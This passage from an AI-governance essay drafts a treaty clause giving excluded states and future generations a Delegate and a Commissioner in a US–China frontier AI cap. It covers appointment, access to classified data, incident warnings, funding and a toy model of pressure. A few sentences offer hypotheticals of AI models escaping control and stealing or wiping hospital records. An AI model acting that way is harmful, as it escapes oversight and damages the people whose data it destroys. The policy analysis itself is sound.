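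The attacker would have to publish its reasons, and the Executive Council would review the attack, but only members could formally complain. If American intelligence mistook a Kenyan weather-forecasting centre for a secret AI project, Kenya could not use the complaints procedure, and the reviewers would be the attacker and its main rival. An agreement between the two powers cannot remove Kenya's legal protection against attack, so Scher and colleagues rely on the right of self-defence in the UN Charter, though it is doubtful that this right covers an attack this early.

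They would presumably say that Kenya should join, since they want nearly every state to do so and members would keep supervised access to chips. Joining would bring little influence, though. Ordinary members could attend a review conference every three years and recommend amendments, which the Council could ignore. The Council's own amendments would take effect as soon as the two powers agreed on them. Scher and colleagues prefer this because an agreement adapts faster when few states have to approve a change. But under this arrangement, a weak member could need a spokesperson almost as much as a non-member would.

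*What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), from the research organisation Forethought, offers outsiders money instead. Nine countries would found a joint project to build AI that can do essentially all economically useful work, and the United States would hold 52% of the votes. Other countries that agreed to stop training frontier models would get cheap restricted access, the right to trade in AI products, promises that members would not use AI to violate their sovereignty, and 10% of the shares. Half of that 10% would be divided equally among countries and half by population. If every UN member except the founders qualified, Kenya would own roughly 0.07% of the project. A board seat would require more than 1% of the investment, so Kenya would get an income but no seat. The proposal concedes that the founding group is "unrepresentative and unjust to most of the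 world's population" but suggests that nothing fairer may be feasible.

Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, imagines that NATO members and China sign a cap and press everyone else to join. In this scenario, outsiders matter mainly because one of them might catch up, which Finke considers a likely reason for a signatory to leave. eva b, writing on LessWrong, takes the perspective of middle powers that cannot compete in the AI race. They can ally with a superpower and hope it respects their sovereignty afterwards, but the post recommends that they form their own coalition to deter anyone, including superpowers, from building superintelligence.

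Even a vague promise to outsiders can reduce support for a treaty. A 2023 draft treaty on computing caps committed its members to work towards distributing AI's benefits globally, and a reader quoted in *International treaty for global compute caps* suspected that this line would deter some countries from signing. A drafter should therefore keep the clause for outsiders short and be able to defend every part of it.

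### Whom to represent and who appoints

> 1\. The Agreement has a Delegate for Outside States and a Commissioner for Future Generations. They may advise on the cap, the definition of an incident, warnings to other countries, any action on other countries' territory, and the end of the Agreement.

The clause creates two offices because a single official would have to choose between the groups, probably in private. Kenya's government might want a looser cap so that clinics with few doctors could use better diagnostic models, while people in 2100 would bear more of the risk if that cap turned out to be a mistake.

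Kenya can speak for itself, so the Delegate holds a shared seat, like a director at the International Monetary Fund, whereas the Commissioner is a full institutional proxy. Neither office covers people persecuted by their own government. The Commissioner could have a right to hear evidence from anyone without their government's consent, but China would probably refuse this if it were a signatory, and the drafter would have to decide whether the right was worth losing the agreement over.

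The list of subjects is deliberately short. Forethought argues that an international project can get most of its benefits by giving countries other than the United States influence over relatively few decisions. The same reasoning applies here, since outsiders have a strong interest in the size of the cap but hardly any in where inspectors stay.

> 2\. The outside states elect the Delegate by majority vote. The heads of national offices for future generations nominate five candidates for Commissioner. Each signatory strikes out two, and the remaining candidate serves one seven-year term. If a signatory misses the deadline, the President of the International Court of Justice strikes out names in its place.

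The signatories could most easily appoint the Delegate themselves, but then the outside states would not have authorised the Delegate. The World Internet Conference report calls for a global framework centred on the UN, which might suggest an election in the General Assembly. The United States would object, since it rejects global governance of AI. The outside states could avoid this objection by organising the election themselves, because the signatories would only need to recognise the winner.

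China could not fairly organise the vote for an official who would then question it, which counts against two otherwise plausible electorates in which it is prominent. The first is China's World AI Cooperation Organization. *World Artificial Intelligence Cooperation Organization (WAICO)* (2026) notes that it requires members only to be sovereign states, whereas Western AI bodies ask for shared democratic values. The second is a UN "Group of Friends" on AI capacity-building, in which *Multilateralism in the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) reports that about 100 states have taken part.

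The strike-out method, which is also used to choose arbitrators, guarantees a Commissioner even if the signatories agree on nothing. If the appointment required consensus, disputes about other subjects could block it. *How to Agree Without Agreeing* (2026) compares statements from Antarctic Treaty meetings before and after Russia invaded Ukraine. The share of Russian statements that recorded disagreement rose from 7% to 44%, while the share for other countries rose from 5% to 6%. The figures show how quickly a war elsewhere can affect Antarctic talks, though they do not measure vetoes, since many of the disagreements blocked nothing.

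Striking out names has a drawback too, since each side will remove the two candidates it fears most. The nominators could respond by choosing five people who would all be a nuisance. Most existing offices for future generations are European, so the rules should also require candidates from several regions.

### When the offices are heard

> 3\. The signatories create both offices by exchange of letters when talks begin, and send the offices every draft on the subjects in paragraph 1. Either office may put the cap on the agenda once a year.

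A treaty cannot create an office in time to advise on that treaty. The exchange of letters solves this, and there is precedent for setting up an institution before its treaty takes effect. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty of 1996 has never come into force, yet its preparatory commission has built and run a worldwide network of monitoring stations. If two leaders settled the whole text over a weekend, the offices would miss the negotiation and would start by proposing amendments.

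Amendments may matter more than the original text. Scholefield, Martin and Barten (2025), in *International Agreements on AI Safety*, found that proposed limits ranged from 10²¹ to 10²⁵ operations and that several researchers expected governments to revise them regularly. In one proposal, members would meet in Geneva at least once a year. In another, the limits could be revised as often as every couple of months.

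Developers keep finding more efficient ways to train models. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computing needed for a given level of capability falls by a factor of three each year. If that continued for five years, a training run at the cap would produce a model that would have needed 243 times as much computing when the two states signed. An unchanged cap would therefore allow more capable models each year, and a proxy that could comment only on proposed changes could not object. That is why paragraph 3 lets the offices raise the subject themselves.

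At renewal, they would compete with companies. Finke notes that a fixed expiry date would give everyone with a stake in the decision a date to lobby around, and that developers might spend the final months preparing for a rush. Finke proposes creating an organisation at the start to work out the conditions for safely relaxing the cap. The Commissioner should advise while that organisation chooses its conditions, since a condition such as "experts agree the risk is low" leaves open whose risk they are judging and how low it has to be.

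The notice period for leaving the agreement also matters to outsiders. Finke recommends four months, about the shortest time in which anyone has built a frontier data centre, so that signatories can stay ahead of an outsider that is catching up. Scher and colleagues recommend twelve months. For Kenya, the notice period is the warning it gets before a race resumes, so it would prefer twelve months and should receive a copy of the notice on the day a signatory gives it.

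### What the offices may see

> 4\. Every three months, inspectors from both signatories certify answers to a published list of questions. The Commissioner and two assistants with security clearance may check the answers against the records. The signatories publish the records after 25 years.

In the draft by Scher and colleagues, the technical body passes everything it learns, unfiltered, to the two signatories, the United States and China, which would keep it from everyone else. The body's head may release details to the public if that seems necessary to reduce the chance of human extinction. This exception would rarely cover lesser harms, such as a model stealing hospital records.

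The "third party rule" used by intelligence agencies is a further obstacle. It bars a government that receives a secret from passing it on without the supplier's permission. Scher and colleagues suggest adapting such practices to protect researchers' and governments' secrets, but acknowledge that the rule can keep information from oversight bodies. If it applied to the Commissioner, either signatory could withhold any file it had supplied, so the clause has to override the rule explicitly for the Commissioner.

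A cryptographic method called a zero-knowledge proof can show that a claim about a computation is true without revealing anything else, but *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025) roughly estimates that this would take 500,000 times as much computing as running a model normally.

Certified answers are more practical. According to *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), in many verification methods the monitored side makes a claim and gives the other side just enough access to confirm it. The same answer can then go to outsiders. The list might consist of questions whose answers would not help anyone build a model, such as whether any training run exceeded the cap, whether either side refused an inspection, and how many incidents affected a third country.

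Answers about the cap should be fairly reliable, because neither rival has much reason to cover for the other. But both might prefer to stay silent about incidents, so someone from outside needs access to the files. If an American model and a Chinese model had each escaped in the same quarter, for example, the two governments could easily agree not to embarrass one another.

Britain has a comparable arrangement. When the government relies on secret evidence in a deportation case, a security-cleared lawyer called a special advocate can see it and argue for the person facing deportation, but afterwards cannot normally discuss the case with them. This restriction would seriously handicap the Delegate, since Kenya could not give sensible instructions about facts it was not allowed to know. It would harm the Commissioner much less, because people born in 2060 could not have given instructions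 anyway. So the Commissioner gets the clearance, and the Delegate relies on the certified answers and the Commissioner's word that they are accurate.

The signatories' security agencies would then have a hidden veto, since they could refuse to clear a Commissioner they disliked. The agencies should therefore vet all five candidates before anyone strikes out a name. Publication after 25 years lets the next generations see how well their Commissioner served them, which gives the Commissioner a reason to serve them well.

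### When there is no time to consult

> 5\. A signatory that reports an incident to the other informs the Delegate within an hour. The signatories immediately warn any country whose people may suffer harm, and if they have not done so within 12 hours, the Delegate does. Neither office may delay an emergency measure, which lapses after 30 days unless the signatories have heard both offices.

AI agreements may need decisions within days. Under the draft by Scher and colleagues, the head of the technical body could change the training limits at once if waiting posed a security risk, but the change would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved it. A member would have 36 hours to acknowledge another member's concern and five days to answer it, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows.

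The power to delay was the strongest that Israel's commissioner had, but it could be dangerous here. If a new training method suddenly made the cap useless, two weeks of consultation could harm the people the Commissioner represents. Paragraph 5 therefore lets an emergency measure take effect before the hearing, but requires the hearing before the measure becomes permanent. Signatories might try to avoid the hearing by declaring the same emergency every 30 days, so renewing a measure should also require a hearing.

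The best model for warnings is the convention on nuclear accidents that governments adopted in September 1986. In April of that year, the Soviet Union did not announce the Chernobyl accident until Swedish monitors had detected the fallout two days later. The convention requires a state to notify "forthwith" any state that such an accident may physically affect, even one that never joined. The United States and China are both parties.

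Stan reports that the United States proposed a narrower trigger for the incident channel, with alerts for AI incidents that count as national security threats. A model that wiped the records of hospitals in Nairobi would hardly threaten American or Chinese security, so neither country would have to send an alert.

Early warnings can also help attackers, because criminals can use a public notice about a software flaw to find it. The Delegate should first send the information privately to each country's computer emergency team and limit it to what defenders need. False alarms are another risk, because people would soon stop reading the warnings if the Delegate sent a false one every week.

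### Reasons, money and removal

> 6\. Each signatory answers a recommendation separately and in writing within 30 days. If its reasons are secret, it gives them to the Commissioner and publishes a summary. The offices may together delay two ordinary decisions a year by 30 days each.

The governments answer separately because a joint answer would let each blame the other for the refusal. The summary is the weak point, since a government could write only "for reasons of national security." The Commissioner could at least announce that the full reasons did not support the summary, without revealing them.

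> 7\. The outside states pay for the Delegate. The signatories pay seven years of the Commissioner's budget into a trust fund when they sign.

If each office cost $2.5 million a year, an invented but plausible figure for ten staff, the Delegate would cost the 191 outside states about $13,000 each. Nearly all of them could afford that, and paying would give them some hold over the Delegate. But a funder's hold over the Commissioner would be a defect. Scher and colleagues would fund their agreement through annual contributions from the Executive Council's members, which suits a technical agency but would let either signatory withhold money from a critical Commissioner. Paying $17.5 million in advance would prevent this for a full term. The UN is unlikely to provide the money, because Chesterman recalls that when governments discussed AI institutions there in 2024, there was "no appetite and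 even less money" for anything ambitious.

> 8\. The outside states may dismiss the Delegate at any time by majority vote. A panel of three judges may dismiss the Commissioner for misconduct. The outside states have a right to both offices, which the signatories may not revoke without the consent of a majority of the outside states.

Two states that make a treaty can normally change it whenever they both want to. The clause's last sentence relies on an exception in Article 37 of the Vienna Convention on the Law of Treaties, under which the parties may not revoke a right they have given to outside states if they intended it to be irrevocable without those states' consent. Unborn people cannot hold such a right, but outside states can hold one that includes the Commissioner, so 191 states could defend the office. However, the United States never ratified the Vienna Convention, and either signatory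 could still leave the agreement, which would end the whole arrangement.

### How much pressure the offices can use and survive

A simple model shows why the clause limits delays to two a year. The model's numbers are all invented, and its units are arbitrary.

Suppose that outsiders want a change to the agreement, such as a stricter cap. The change would spare them harm worth H and cost the signatories C. The signatories care about outsiders a little, so they count only a fraction w of that harm. The offices can also impose a cost D on them by delaying a decision or causing bad publicity if they refuse. The signatories accept the change if

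wH + D ≥ C.

| Situation | wH | D | wH + D | C | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The offices can only speak (H = 200, w = 0.05) | 10 | 0 | 10 | 30 | No |
| They can also delay or embarrass | 10 | 25 | 35 | 30 | Yes |
| Their pressure is weaker | 10 | 15 | 25 | 30 | No |
| They only speak, but early, when the change is cheap | 10 | 0 | 10 | 10 | Yes, just |
| They only speak, but signatories care three times as much | 30 | 0 | 30 | 30 | Yes, just |

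The change would benefit outsiders nearly seven times as much as it would harm the signatories, yet the signatories refuse it when the offices can only speak. With D = 25, they lose 25 by refusing and a net 20 by accepting (a loss of 30 minus the value of 10 they place on the change), so they accept. Proposing the change earlier can replace pressure, because signatories who would lose 30 from a change to a finished treaty may lose only 10 from the same change to a first draft.

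Each forced change leaves the signatories 20 worse off. If closing the offices would leave them 50 a year worse off, through lost reputation and angry neighbours, they will accept two forced changes a year (40) but would close the offices rather than accept three (60). Changes they make willingly do not count towards that limit, because these leave them no worse off.

Three forced changes in the first year would save outsiders 600, but the offices would then close. Two a year would save them 400 annually, or 2,000 over the five-year agreement. Forcing only two a year is better here unless nearly everything important happens in the first year.

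The weaker pressure in the table has the worst result. When D is 15, the signatories refuse the change and accept the loss of 15. After four such refusals they have lost 60, so they close the offices, which have achieved nothing. A drafter should either give an office enough power to change decisions or limit it to persuasion.

It is hard to say where D would come from in practice. Publicity might work in the United States. *How could the US and China verifiably slow AI?* (josefely, 2026) cites an AP-NORC poll from October in which 64% of American adults thought AI was developing too fast. A Commissioner who called the cap too loose would have a receptive audience there, but a Delegate asking for cheaper access for Kenya would not. In China the government controls the press, so publicity at home would do little.

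Trade may be a better source of pressure. LawAI's *Treaty-Following AI* raises the possibility that middle powers could set conditions for access to their markets. Finke thinks signatories would comply mainly to protect their reputation, which is more valuable if they still profit from trade with countries that lack advanced AI.

Among other simplifications, the model treats the signatories as one government. Suppose there are two signatories, and two forced changes would cost them 40 in total, with 35 of that falling on one state, while closing the offices would cost each state 25. Jointly they would keep the offices, but the state bearing 35 would rather close them. If either state can close the offices alone, they will close. This is a strong reason for paragraph 8 and for paying the Commissioner in advance.

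It also assumes that the offices are right. D has the same effect whether the change helps outsiders or hurts them, so a Commissioner who wrongly believed that a stricter cap would save lives could force it through and delay a cure. Nobody can measure H for people in 2060, and a government's w may rise or fall after an election. Officials who fear closure may also stop raising awkward subjects long before they reach the limit, and the offices would then survive but do little good.

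The figure of two changes a year is therefore only illustrative. A real drafter would have to guess the limit, set the initial figure below it and revise that figure at renewal.

### Scoring the mechanisms

The tables below apply the six questions to each mechanism as it would work alongside the two-state agreement. A score of 2 means the answer is good for the absent stakeholders, 1 means it is partly good and 0 means it is bad. A high score in the last column means the signatories would find it hard to close the mechanism. The scores are judgements and should not be added up.

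**For excluded states**

| Mechanism | Who authorised it? | Who can remove it? | What does it know? | When is it heard? | What can it compel? | Can signatories abolish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner in one signatory, on the Welsh model | 0: that state's ministers | 0: not the excluded states | 1: its government's papers, not Kenya's wishes | 1: while one side prepares | 1: reasons from one side | 1: needs a new law, but ministers control the money |
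| UN envoy | 1: an official whom UN members elect | 0: only the Secretary-General | 1: can ask governments, but sees only public text | 0: after the announcement | 0: nothing | 0: the UN has already refused the money |
| Observer seat | 2: Kenya sends its own diplomat | 2: Kenya can recall them | 1: Kenya's wishes, but not every paper | 1: in meetings, not at leaders' summits | 0: no vote or right to an answer | 0: hosts can stop inviting |
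| Bloc with a shared seat | 2: members choose the speaker | 1: some must wait for a term to end | 1: agreed views only | 1: as for observers | 1: members can withhold goods or cooperation | 1: they can close the seat, not the bloc |
| Open forum | 2: each state speaks for itself | 2: each state can recall its delegate | 1: own wishes, no test results | 0: meets apart from the talks | 0: nothing binding | 1: a UN majority can keep it |
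| Complaint or lawsuit | 2: the injured state brings it | 2: it can drop the case | 1: depends on access to documents | 0: usually after the harm | 1: findings or orders, if signatories consented | 0: they can withdraw consent |
| Delegate in the draft clause | 2: outside states vote | 2: outside states can dismiss | 1: certified answers, not records | 2: from the first draft | 1: reasons and short delays | 1: needs outside states' consent, unless a signatory leaves |

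An EU commissioner would do no better than the UN envoy for most excluded states, since only 27 of them belong to the EU.

Future people can have only second-best answers on who authorises a proxy and who can remove it, so the scores in the first two columns of their table go no higher than 1. Observers, blocs and open forums share a row because the speakers in all of them work for living governments.

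**For future people**

| Mechanism | Who authorised it? | Who can remove it? | What does it know? | When is it heard? | What can it compel? | Can signatories abolish it? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commissioner in one signatory, on the Welsh model | 0: ministers it reviews | 1: a fixed term protects it | 1: long-term research, few secrets | 1: while one side prepares | 1: reasons from one side | 1: needs a new law, but ministers control the money |
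| UN envoy | 1: somebody outside the agreement | 0: the Secretary-General, at any time | 1: long-term research, public text | 0: after the announcement | 0: nothing | 0: the UN has already refused the money |
| Observers, blocs and open forums | 0: governments of the living | 0: the same governments | 0: no duty to study the future | 1: observers and blocs may be present | 0: their leverage serves the living | 0: nothing obliges anyone to keep raising the future |
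| Complaint or lawsuit | 1: a court accepts a spokesperson | 1: a court can reject an unsuitable one | 1: depends on access to documents | 0: seldom before a decision | 1: orders, if a law applies | 1: courts last, but few rules cover AI |
| Commissioner in the draft clause | 1: outsiders nominate, signatories only strike out | 1: judges, for misconduct | 1: secret records, but only guesses about wishes | 2: from the first draft | 1: reasons and short delays | 1: needs outside states' consent, unless a signatory leaves |

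The draft clause scores well partly because its design started from these six questions. It is also the only mechanism in the tables that nobody has tried or even proposed to a government, while the others have been around for years, long enough for their faults to show.
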